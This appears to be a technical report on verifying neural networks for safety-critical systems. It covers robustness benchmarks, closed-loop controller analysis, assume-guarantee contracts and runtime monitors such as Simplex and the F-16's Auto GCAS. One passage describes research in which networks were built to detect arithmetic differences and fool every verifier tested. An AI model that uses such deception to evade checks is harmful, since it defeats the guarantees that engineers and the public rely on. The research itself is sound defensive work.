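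The overall 94% depends on the mix of problems. Almost a third concern the tiny sentence classifiers, and without those problems the winner's share falls to 91%. Participants propose many of the benchmarks, vote on which ones belong in the main track, and can tune their tools, but the proposers of several image benchmarks removed the easiest problems in advance. A deliberately simple tool that used bound propagation without splitting solved 46% of the main track. It proved none of the CIFAR-100 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127.

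Vibecheck, the second-place tool, solved 3,108 problems. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The judges found no errors in its answers.

A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. Some of the problems for VGG16, a large network, allow only one pixel to change, so most of the network's units can never switch between on and off. Difficulty also depends on how the network is written. For one benchmark, researchers rewrote networks to compute the same function with more units that could be either on or off. NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, solved 90% of the problems in this benchmark, while the two leading tools solved them all.

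### What local robustness leaves out

Most of the image problems in VNN-COMP concern local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at an image if changing each pixel value by up to a small fixed amount never changes the label it assigns. Researchers chose this property because they could take the images from training data and did not have to define what a car looks like.

A common limit allows each value in an image to change by at most one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A small colour photograph from the CIFAR-10 collection has 3,072 values, so about 3³⁰⁷², or 10¹⁴⁶⁶, digital images lie within that limit. A proof covers all of them, but they look the same to a person. The proof does not apply to a photograph of the same object taken from another angle or in fog, and it does not show that the label is correct.

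Checking even a small region of inputs can take hours. Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary points. At one point, proving that the advice stayed the same took six seconds when each rescaled input could vary by 0.01, but four hours when it could vary by 0.1. At another, a change of 0.05 could alter the advice.

A global property would cover all inputs. No useful classifier can keep the same label under every small change to the input, because the label has to change somewhere. Katz and colleagues instead required the outputs to change by at most a fixed amount. The tool checks this by analysing two copies of the network together, which doubles the number of units. In 2017 this method worked only for small networks. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) adapts zonotopes to the same problem.

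Comparing two copies of a network also lets engineers check monotonicity, meaning whether an output always rises when a particular input rises. VNN-COMP's 2026 file format can express such properties directly. In a new benchmark of 50 monotonicity properties for ACAS Xu networks, four tools found counterexamples to all 50.

Another approach uses a second network to describe realistic changes. In one benchmark, a generator network produces slanted versions of handwritten digits, and tools try to prove that the classifier still recognizes every version the generator can produce. Several tools solved all 72 problems, mostly by proof. In another benchmark, a generator produces camera images of a vehicle at a given distance, and tools check whether a second part of the network estimates that distance correctly. The two best tools solved 20 of the 21 problems. These properties are closer to what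 a driver needs, but a proof covers only images the generator can produce.

### The price in accuracy

Ordinarily trained networks are often hard to verify, because small changes to the input can switch many of their units on or off. To make a network easier to verify, researchers can calculate bounds on its outputs during training, for all permitted changes to an image, and adjust the weights to improve the worst case within those bounds. This keeps the bounds narrow but rules out many networks that would classify more accurately.

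Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained this way. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no permitted change alters the label.

| Images and permitted change per pixel value | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Verifier ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps out of 255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
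| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Guaranteeing robustness to a change of eight steps, which a person would barely notice, therefore lowers accuracy by almost 40 percentage points, and the guarantee still covers only about a third of the images. A car that failed to recognize two objects in five would be dangerous even if its classifications were robust.

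The wider network is more accurate than the standard one but has a lower certified accuracy. The verifier had 1,000 seconds per image and ran out of time on more than twice as many images as with the standard network, which may explain the lower figure. Better tools could therefore raise the certified accuracy without any change to the network.

### Rounding and wrong answers

Most verifiers analyze a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but computers round their results. In the 32-bit arithmetic that graphics processors often use, 100,000,000 + 1 equals 100,000,000. The calculation (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 therefore gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. The deployed network may compute 0 even though a verifier may have correctly proved that the exact result is 1.

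Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed. It measured the accumulated error every few thousand steps and restored its equations if the error grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that rounding errors could defeat a verifier's guarantee. The researchers trained networks to be robust and then constructed images that exploited these errors. They suggested modeling the deployed arithmetic exactly in the verifier or using networks that calculate with whole numbers.

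Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, found that a verifier can correctly bound a network's exact result, despite its own rounding errors, and still be wrong about the deployed network. The deployed network may add its numbers in a different order or at a different precision, and its result can then fall outside those bounds. The researchers built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour accordingly, and these networks misled every verifier tested. An ordinary network is unlikely to contain such a mechanism by accident, so this attack mainly matters when engineers do not trust a network's supplier. The researchers also argue that guarantees about the deployed arithmetic require much more computation.

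Rounding also complicates the competition. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the stated limits, so one tool could receive credit for proving a property and another for refuting it. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the limits exactly. If its output misses the required range by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the judges do not use it to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

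Ordinary bugs also cause wrong answers. The judges recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the tool NeuralSAT and 58 from nnenum. The winner had one, in a benchmark where researchers had hidden counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss. Such benchmarks are necessary because nobody knows the correct answers to most of the difficult problems. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported that all 200 properties were true, while the next best tool proved 123. ACT's result is weak evidence that all 200 are true, because it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Nobody has produced a counterexample to any of the 200, but the proposers had already removed the images for which a standard search found one. The organizers eventually want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

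### Transformers and language models

Current language models are transformers, which are harder to analyse than ReLU networks of the same size. Their attention mechanism, which determines how strongly each part of the input influences the others, multiplies quantities that all depend on the same input. Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds on these products because it treats the factors as unrelated. If x lies between −1 and 1, for example, it calculates that x × x also lies between −1 and 1, although a square is never negative.

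The vision transformers in VNN-COMP have at most 76,000 parameters. To make them verifiable, their designers used fewer layers and attention heads and a simpler kind of internal scaling. The transformers classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The largest open-weight language models have had around a trillion parameters since 2025, about 13 million times as many as these transformers and 7,000 times as many as VGG16.

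Researchers have proved narrower claims about real language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and certifies how attention heads in its first two layers distribute their attention when the input changes within fixed limits. On the first layer, the paper's method did better than CROWN, the older bound-propagation method on which α,β-CROWN builds. These results concern individual layers near the input, so they do not establish limits on the text the model can produce. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also applies verification to language models, using CORA, and notes that verifiers for large networks usually give up the guarantee of reaching an answer and keep only soundness.

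The sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP avoid the problem by leaving the language model out of the proof. A separate model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, which a network with 4,000 parameters then classifies, for example to recognize when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. Researchers generated rewordings of each sentence and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The tools proved that 418 of the 1,080 boxes contain only correctly classified points and found counterexamples in the other 662. Some of these counterexamples may be harmless, because a point in a box may not correspond to any real sentence. A new rewording may also fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) proposes formal certificates of fairness for language models, whose predictions can change when someone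 replaces a word with a synonym.

A claim about every possible text is much harder to check. Language models read tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that can only run the model, without looking inside it, may have to try every sequence. It therefore recommends restricting claims to sets of texts with a precise structure, such as those that a simple grammar generates.

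They also reject the common alternative of limiting how much each layer can amplify a change in its input. These limits multiply across layers, so if each of 20 layers can at most double a change, the guarantee for the whole model allows a factor of about a million, even if the real effect is small. Making the limits strict enough to be useful would prevent attention from focusing sharply on one token, and models need this focus for step-by-step procedures.

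Large models are hard to verify directly because of their size. Researchers also lack specifications to verify them against, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026). The paper recommends that engineers keep such models out of direct control of a vehicle or robot, and concentrate proofs on smaller components whose correct behaviour they can define.

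## Neural networks inside a control loop, 2018 to 2026

A proof about a network alone does not show that a vehicle is safe. Suppose a verifier proves that a car's network always brakes fully when an obstacle is less than 40 metres away. The car in the earlier example was travelling at 20 m/s and checked its distance only every 0.1 seconds, so under this rule it could brake too late. Whether the rule is safe depends on the speed, the brakes and the delay, none of which are described in the network.

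A network can also give a poor command and make up for it at the next step, as ACAS X does when it strengthens mild advice, so one bad output does not prove that the vehicle is unsafe. To find out whether it is, engineers have to analyse the closed loop, in which the controller, the physical process and the sensors each affect the next.

### Bounding the network and the motion in turn

Most tools assume that the network reads the state at fixed intervals and that its command stays constant in between. They start with a set of possible states and repeat three steps:

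1. Bound the commands that the network can give for any state in the set, for example by bound propagation.
2. Bound the vehicle's motion until the next reading, for every state in the set and every command within those bounds.
3. Use the resulting reachable set as the start of the next round.

If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the vehicle is safe for the period analysed. But each round starts from the previous round's over-approximation, so the errors compound.

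Suppose x is a vehicle's distance in metres from the centre of its lane, and in each round the network steers it halfway back by applying the correction u = −0.5x. The new position is x + u = 0.5x, so a vehicle that starts within 1 metre of the centre is within a millimetre of it after ten rounds. A simple interval-based tool computes that x lies between −1 and 1 and u between −0.5 and 0.5. It adds the two ranges and gets a new position between −1.5 and 1.5, because it does not record that the network always steers towards the centre. The computed range grows by half in every round. It extends 58 metres to each side after ten rounds and more than 3 kilometres after twenty.

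Better tools track how the command u depends on the position x. If a tool proves that u is always within 0.05 of −0.5x, the new position is within 0.05 of 0.5x, and the range shrinks towards ±0.1 metres. These linear bounds fit a network less closely over a wide range of inputs, so once a set starts to grow, it tends to grow faster. A common remedy is to split the starting set into small pieces and analyse each one separately.

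### What the tools could prove in 2026

The ARCH-COMP competition has a category for neural-network controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe its eighth round, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. The systems had 2 to 12 state variables, and the proofs had to cover 0.4 to 40 seconds of system behaviour. No network had more than a thousand units or five hidden layers, so all were far smaller than the largest networks in VNN-COMP. The table shows some of the results.

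| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden units | Time covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control when the car ahead brakes | 6 | 100 | 5 s | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
| Wheeled vehicle reaching a target | 4 | 500 | 10 s | Three tools proved it, in 7 to 11 seconds |
| Drone reaching and holding a height | 12 | 192 | 5 s | CORA proved it in 33 seconds, CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes |
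| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 128 | 6 s | CROWN-Reach proved it in 135 seconds, CORA in 412 |
| Same robot, trained for robustness | 4 | 128 | 6 s | All four tools proved it, CORA in 2.3 seconds |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | – | 10 s | CORA proved it for a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 s | No tool proved it |

The cart's network acts every 0.02 seconds, so analyzing ten seconds takes 500 rounds. CORA succeeded only after its developers reduced the starting set to 40% of its original width in each of four dimensions, which left 2.6% of the original volume.

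On the docking problem, simulations looked stable, but CORA computed a reachable set that "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the safety requirement, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft. The starting set also leaves little room for error, because at its corner nearest the other spacecraft the limit is 0.403 m/s and the fastest permitted starting speed is 0.396 m/s. Another tool, JuliaReach, proved the property after its developers halved the range of starting velocities.

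The tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, though JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them. On the robot benchmark, the training of the network mattered more than the choice of tool, and CORA needed 180 times longer for the ordinary network than for the robust one. Some controllers were unsafe, including that of a simulated aeroplane, for which three tools found starting states that led it to break its limits. No improvement in the analysis could have proved that controller safe.

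The results also depend on how the tools model the loop. In one benchmark, a network must bring a pendulum within a certain range of angles and hold it there. Three tools proved that the network does this when it acts every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, models the network as acting continuously, and in that model it found a run where the pendulum arrives too late.

### Proving a safe envelope first

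A proof that covers five seconds of cruise control is of little use on a three-hour drive. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, remove the time limit by dividing the work between two kinds of tool:

1. A theorem prover shows, in differential dynamic logic, that the vehicle stays safe forever if its controller gives only certain commands in each state. These permitted commands form the safe envelope.
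2. Software turns the envelope into a condition on the network. In every state that satisfies the proof's invariant, the network must choose a permitted command.
3. A neural-network verifier checks this condition.

For the car, the invariant is v² ≤ 2b(m − x), which means that it can still stop. The earlier proof allowed the controller either to brake fully or to accelerate at A. A network can choose any acceleration a in between, and its choice is safe if

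v² + (a + b)(aε² + 2εv) ≤ 2b(m − x).

The condition is slightly different if the car would stop before the next check. At 20 m/s and 41 metres from the obstacle, with the same brakes and delay as before, the network must brake at about 2.5 m/s² or harder. If the verifier finds no state in which the car can still stop but the network violates the condition for that state, every command preserves the invariant, and the car is safe on a drive of any length. No error accumulates, because the verifier does not track the motion from one round to the next.

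The condition contains v², and most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore enclose each curve between straight segments and give the verifier the resulting linear problems. When the verifier reports a possible violation, another solver can check the exact condition in that region, where the network reduces to a single linear formula. This check is manageable because it involves only the network's few inputs. Their software also groups conditions that apply to the same inputs. In the aircraft problem below, a simple expansion could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, and grouping reduced them to 19,000.

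Teuber and colleagues applied the method to research networks that give vertical advice like that of ACAS X, such as "do not climb". (The ACAS Xu networks give turning advice.) They took the envelope from the ACAS X proof by Jeannin and colleagues. The system has a separate network, with 270 ReLU units, for each possible piece of previous advice. They analysed eight of these networks, considered only intruders in level flight and ignored the advice "clear of conflict".

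Two networks passed, each in about 20 minutes. The system uses them after it has advised "do not climb" or "do not descend". The other six failed, and the software took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours on each to list every region of inputs where the network left the envelope. Each list contains between 5,259 and 49,428 regions. In one encounter, the system has told the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, and the network then advises a descent at the same rate, which leads to a near collision six seconds later. Some of the other regions may be harmless, because the envelope does not allow for later advice that corrects a mistake. Teuber and colleagues also partly searched encounters with climbing or descending intruders, and found counterexamples even for the two networks that had passed.

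Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship in wind. It performed very well on average, but verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space, where unlikely gusts could make it fail. They say the main obstacle to further case studies is a shortage of networks that are safe for unlimited time.

### The missing specification for cameras

All these networks receive numbers with a physical meaning, such as speeds and distances. A camera produces pixels, so a safe envelope is useful only if another component correctly converts those pixels into distances. One requirement for that component is "if the image shows a pedestrian, report one". To prove that the component meets this requirement, engineers would need a formula that determines which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. Such a formula could replace the network, but nobody has one.

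Researchers have looked for substitutes, often using an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway or runway. Its network, TaxiNet, estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centre line and how far its heading is off, and a simple controller then steers it back. It is easy to state that the aircraft must stay on the pavement, but engineers would have to define every image that looks like a runway to specify the network's inputs.

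Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained a second network to produce those images. (This is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz who led the work on Reluplex.) They trained it on 10,000 flight-simulator images of the same 200 metres of runway. Its inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that account for other variation, such as where the painted dashes appear. Connecting it to the steering network gives a combined network with four inputs, which existing tools can analyse.

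The researchers divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree. For each cell they calculated the smallest and largest steering angle the combined network could command, then used these to work out which cells the aircraft could reach next. If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, it reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. This guarantee holds indefinitely because the reachable set eventually stops changing. Near the edge of the runway, with the aircraft pointing outwards, the analysis was inconclusive.

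As with the image generators in VNN-COMP, the guarantee covers only images the generator can produce. To see what that leaves out, Katz, Corso and colleagues measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator could make. Most were close, and in the worst case the runway's edge line was at a slightly different angle. But this test cannot detect what is missing from the training data, and the researchers left other weather and times of day to future work. They also had to simplify the images a great deal. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) notes that the original colour images had 200 × 360 pixels, or 216,000 values, while the verified version used 8 × 16 grey pixels, or 128 values.

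### Describing perception by its errors

Another approach ignores the pixels and describes only how large the network's errors tend to be. Engineers can run the network on images with known answers and use the errors to set a limit. With 999 such images, for example, they could use the 990th smallest error. The error on a new image from the same source then has at least a 99% chance of staying within the limit. A closed-loop analysis can treat the network's estimate as the true position plus or minus this limit. However, the 99% applies to a single image, so the error would exceed the limit about ten times on a trip with 1,000 images.

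Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, keep the whole pattern of errors instead of a single limit. They ran the full-size TaxiNet, which has 24 layers, on 11,108 images and counted how often it confused one range of headings with another:

| True heading | Network reports range 0 | Range 1 | Range 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range 0 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
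| Range 1 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Range 2 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

A second table does the same for the distance from the centre line. The two tables replace the camera and the network in a model of the aircraft, so the analysis doesn't depend on the network's size. A probabilistic model checker then calculates the chance that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees off course.

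The percentages are estimates. The 0% in the second row is based on 2,101 images, so it rules out only error rates above about 0.14%, with 95% confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also calculate a confidence interval for the final probability. That interval is valid only if the test images are representative and conditions do not change after the test, because a network tested in sunshine may make different mistakes in rain.

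The model also treats the error at each step as independent of earlier errors. If the true heading stays in range 2, the chance of five consecutive reports of range 0 is 0.377⁵, or 0.8%. On a real taxiway, low sun could cause the same mistake in image after image, and five in a row could then be almost as likely as one. Aircraft leave taxiways more because of repeated errors than isolated ones, so assuming independence could make the result much too optimistic.

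### Contracts between components

An assume-guarantee contract specifies what a component guarantees and under which conditions. A laser sensor's contract might be "if there is no rain or snow, the reported distance is within 1 metre of the true one". The braking software's contract might begin "if the reported distance is within 1 metre of the true one". The sensor's guarantee satisfies the software's assumption, so the two contracts can form part of a proof about the whole car. If a manufacturer retrains one network, engineers need to check only that it still meets its contract.

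*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines contracts supported by different kinds of evidence. Users can prove a contract in the theorem prover Lean, test it in simulation or assume it, for instance because a supplier vouches for it. Each contract has a probability of holding, which is 1 if there is a proof. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold with a probability of at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. The tool applies such rules up to the level of the whole system and records which evidence supports each claim.

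The main case study is an emergency braking system that uses the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar's supplier guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's supplier guarantees its accuracy in clear air. The camera has no guarantee. When both guarantees apply, the radar and laser readings are close to the true distance. The median is either one of these two or lies between them, so it is also close, whatever the camera reports. Vin and colleagues proved this in Lean. The proof covers 35% of the simulated traffic situations, so they could devote all their testing to the other 65%.

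After eight hours of simulation, ScenicProver established with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%, compared with 91.55% without the sensor guarantees. With the guarantees, 15 minutes of testing gave a better result than eight hours without them. In a second study, of a drone flying along a wall in wind, the corresponding figures were 99.81% and 99.61%, with 99.9% confidence. Vin and colleagues wrote the Lean proofs for the car by hand, which took considerable time. Claude Code wrote the proofs for the drone study, which was about as complex, in a few minutes. This was safe because ScenicProver generates the statements to be proved from the contracts, and Lean checks the proofs.

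These studies show that the method makes better use of testing time, but they provide little evidence about real perception. The simulated camera in the braking study reported the true distance plus a little random noise, without using a neural network. Vin and colleagues also assumed that full braking works as specified with a probability of 99%, so the result could not have exceeded 99%, however good the sensors were. The figures apply to the simulator, and the researchers leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. Even in the simulator, a bound of 94.59% allows a failure in one encounter out of 18.

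### An agenda for vehicles with foundation models

Foundation models are large, general-purpose networks, such as language models and models that interpret both images and text. Developers have begun to use them in cars and drones, for example to interpret unusual scenes. In their research agenda, Zheng and colleagues advise against giving such models direct control and propose surrounding them with a structure that engineers could verify piece by piece.

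In this structure, the model turns sensor data into an explicit description of the scene, with objects, positions and relations. Ordinary software plans from that description, and contracts govern each boundary between components. A report of a pedestrian should include the position, how long it is valid, the uncertainty and the conditions under which the model is reliable. If these conditions do not hold, the model should output "unknown" instead of its best guess. NeuroSymLand, which selects landing sites for drones, already works partly this way. It converts camera images into statements with probabilities and applies safety rules to them.

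Foundation models could also help write specifications. A tool called TARGET uses one to translate traffic laws into a restricted formal language. Other software checks the translation and generates driving tests from it. Zheng and colleagues treat everything a model writes as a proposal, which a separate checker must confirm wherever a precise check exists. But a rule can pass a consistency check even if the model has left out an exception in the law.

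The agenda identifies four unsolved problems:

- **Requirements.** "Maintain a safe distance" has no precise meaning until someone specifies the speed, the weather and the acceptable uncertainty.
- **Scene descriptions.** If the model omits a pedestrian, the planner can follow every rule correctly and still hit the person.
- **Combining evidence.** A proof, a test result and a supplier's promise have different strengths, and Zheng and colleagues oppose merging them into one confidence score.
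- **Change after approval.** A model update or a new environment can invalidate earlier evidence, so engineers need to know which claims to check again.

The second problem is another form of the missing specification for cameras. Contracts state the assumption about perception explicitly, but someone must still show that it holds on real roads, and Zheng and colleagues expect this to require testing wherever proof is impossible. They recommend starting with tasks whose results can be clearly checked, such as translating code, before moving on to complete vehicles. They leave direct verification of foundation models until last, beginning with small models that only screen the outputs of other models.

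## Runtime safeguards and certification of learned functions

Engineers who cannot prove that a neural network is safe can put a smaller program around it and verify that instead. In this approach, called runtime assurance, a monitor lets the network control the vehicle until it nears an unsafe state, then switches control to a simpler, verified fallback. The proof depends on the monitor, the fallback and the accuracy of the monitor's information, rather than on the network's size or training.

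### Switching while braking can still succeed

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha developed in the late 1990s. A main controller, which doesn't need to be verified, normally drives the vehicle. A fallback controller is simple enough to verify, though its driving may be slow or uncomfortable. At fixed intervals, a monitor selects which controller's command the vehicle follows. Engineers must verify the monitor too.

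The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the vehicle is still in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the fallback can keep it safe indefinitely. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to find the switching point, which is to shrink the set of recoverable states by the furthest the system can move between two checks.

The car in the earlier proof is in a recoverable state, meaning that it can still brake to a stop before the obstacle, only if B = v² − 2b(m − x) is zero or negative. If the car can brake at 5 m/s² and accelerate at 2 m/s², B rises at a rate of at most 14v. With a top speed of 40 m/s and a check every 0.1 seconds, B can rise by at most 14 × 40 × 0.1 = 56 between checks. The monitor is therefore safe if it switches to the brakes whenever B is above −56. At 20 m/s, it does so when the car is within 45.6 metres of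 the obstacle.

That margin is larger than necessary because it assumes top speed. A monitor that uses the car's actual speed and the network's proposed acceleration can accept any command within the safe envelope described earlier, because the car will still be able to stop at the next check.

| What the monitor assumes at 20 m/s | Distance at which it must switch |
|---|---|
| Top speed and full acceleration | 45.6 m |
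| Actual speed and full acceleration | 42.8 m |
| Actual speed, and the network proposes to hold it | 42.0 m |
| Actual speed, and the network proposes to brake at 2.5 m/s² | 41.0 m |

The safety proof is a short induction that holds whatever command the network proposes. If the monitor accepts the command, the car is in a recoverable state at the next check. If the monitor rejects it, the car brakes, which also keeps it in a recoverable state.

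The monitor can also compute reachable sets while the vehicle is moving. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), a car switches to its safety controller when its reachable set overlaps an obstacle or the reachable set of another vehicle. This can handle obstacles not known in advance, but it takes much more computation than checking one inequality. For systems with many components, *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) combines Simplex with assume-guarantee contracts and derives each component's switching condition from its contract's assumptions about the others.

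### Correcting a command instead of replacing the controller

A Simplex monitor can take a car from steady speed to full braking in a single step. A safety filter instead changes the main controller's command only as much as safety requires. Two common kinds are control barrier functions and shields.

A control barrier function turns a barrier certificate into a limit on commands. For the car, let h = 2b(m − x) − v², which is positive while the car has room to spare. The filter requires that h never fall faster than γh, where γ is a constant that engineers choose. As h gets closer to zero it has to fall more slowly, so it never becomes negative. Since h changes at the rate −2v(a + b) when the car's acceleration is a, the network may command any acceleration up to

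a ≤ γh / (2v) − b.

With γ = 1 per second, a car travelling at 20 m/s has these limits:

| Distance to the obstacle | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 400 | 5 m/s², more than the car can manage |
| 60 m | 200 | 0 |
| 50 m | 100 | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s², full braking |

If the network outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s² from 60 metres away, the filter reduces it to zero, but it leaves a gentle braking command unchanged. The car slows smoothly, but the filter starts to intervene much earlier than a Simplex monitor would. A larger γ delays the intervention and makes it harsher. The formula assumes continuous control, so a computer that acts every 0.1 seconds also needs a margin for the delay.

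Shields suit systems that choose between separate actions, such as "faster", "same speed" and "slower". Software computes a shield in advance from a finite model by marking every state in which all available actions lead to a crash or to a marked state, and repeating this until it finds no new ones.

Suppose a robot is moving towards a wall at 3 squares per step. In each step, it can change its speed by at most 1 before it moves. To stop, it must move 2 squares, then 1, then 0, so it needs 3 squares. If the wall is 6 squares away, it can keep its speed for one more step and still have the 3 squares it needs to stop. If the wall is 5 squares away, keeping its speed would leave only 2, so the shield blocks every action except "slower".

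For vehicles that use foundation models, Zheng and colleagues recommend combining a Simplex monitor and a verified fallback with either shielding or switching when the monitor detects a violation.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The F-16 fighter has used a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 2014. A human pilot is the main controller, and Auto GCAS takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the fallback as a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

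The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. According to the laboratory, flying a controllable aircraft into the ground causes 75% of F-16 fatalities, and the system can prevent an estimated 98% of these. The US Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that in two of the saves, pilots lost consciousness in hard manoeuvres and regained it during the automatic pull-up. The system had activated at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground.

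Fighter pilots often fly low or dive at the ground deliberately, so a monitor with a wide safety margin would interrupt them constantly. Auto GCAS limits these nuisance activations by waiting until the pull-up can only just succeed. The programme's manager told Air Force Magazine that in its first save, the system recovered an aircraft from a steep attack dive "at the very last possible second". The official counts do not include unnecessary activations, so they do not show how well the system avoids them.

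Avoiding the ground is also easier than avoiding traffic, because the ground does not move and engineers can map it in advance. Collins Aerospace, formerly Rockwell Collins, has demonstrated runtime assurance for traffic avoidance with a Boeing test aircraft. In the system described in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a neural network and a conventional backup planner each propose a way to avoid an intruder. A monitor predicts the paths of both aircraft and selects one of the plans. The tests included a deliberately defective network, to check that the monitor would reject its plans.

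Collins also analysed a Boeing collision-avoidance network with Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. The analysis showed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Engineers can correct a fault like this before flight, and a monitor can guard against similar faults that the analysis missed.

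### What the monitor depends on

The induction for the car assumes the monitor runs at every check. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a fault in the operating system could crash the monitor or the fallback, and the guarantee would then fail. The software underneath therefore needs the same scrutiny as the monitor.

The monitor also needs the car's speed and distance from the obstacle. If the distance could be wrong by 1 metre and the speed by 0.5 m/s, the monitor must allow for the worst combination and switch at 45.9 metres instead of 42.8. This adds only 3.1 metres, but someone has to establish those error limits. If the distance comes from a camera network, the monitor depends on the same kind of component it was supposed to guard against. If the network missed a pedestrian, both the main controller and the monitor would have wrong information, unless the monitor had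 another sensor, such as radar.

False readings can also make a safeguard cause an accident, even when the safeguard is much simpler than a neural network. The flight computers on the Qantas A330 pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening, and MCAS did much the same on the 737 MAX.

The fallback has to work in the conditions the vehicle meets. On a wet road, brakes that normally provide 5 m/s² might provide only 3. The car would then need 66.7 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so a monitor that switched at 42.8 metres would act too late.

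Some vehicles have no simple safe state. A car can usually stop, but an aeroplane has to keep flying until it lands. Auto GCAS can use a manoeuvre that lasts only a few seconds because a pilot takes over afterwards, but an unmanned aircraft might need a fallback that can fly all the way to a runway. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) asks why a fallback that can guarantee safe performance shouldn't fly the aircraft all the time. A fallback that only brakes a car clearly can't replace the main controller, because it can't drive the car to its destination. A more capable fallback is harder to verify, and keeping it in reserve is harder to justify.

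*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* mentions designs that do not assume the fallback is safe. The monitor has to check the fallback's plan during operation, before letting the main controller continue. Part of the proof therefore moves from the design stage to the vehicle, where a computer has to finish it within each control period.

Returning control to the main controller can also cause repeated switching. Suppose the monitor takes over from the network 42.8 metres from the obstacle. After 0.1 seconds of braking, the car is travelling at 19.5 m/s with 40.83 metres left. At that speed the monitor requires only 40.77 metres, so it hands control back. If the network accelerates, the monitor has to intervene again 0.1 seconds later. Behind a moving lorry, the switching could continue for as long as the car follows it.

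*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) prevents such rapid switching with a dwell time, a period during which the fallback keeps control so that the car can settle. But a dwell time of two seconds would slow the car from 20 to 10 m/s, even if the network needed only a slight correction. If this happens often, the fallback does much of the driving and the better-performing network brings little benefit. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) states that safety filters can also switch rapidly between commands, and therefore favours Simplex for computers with limited capacity.

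### Will a safe wrapper satisfy regulators?

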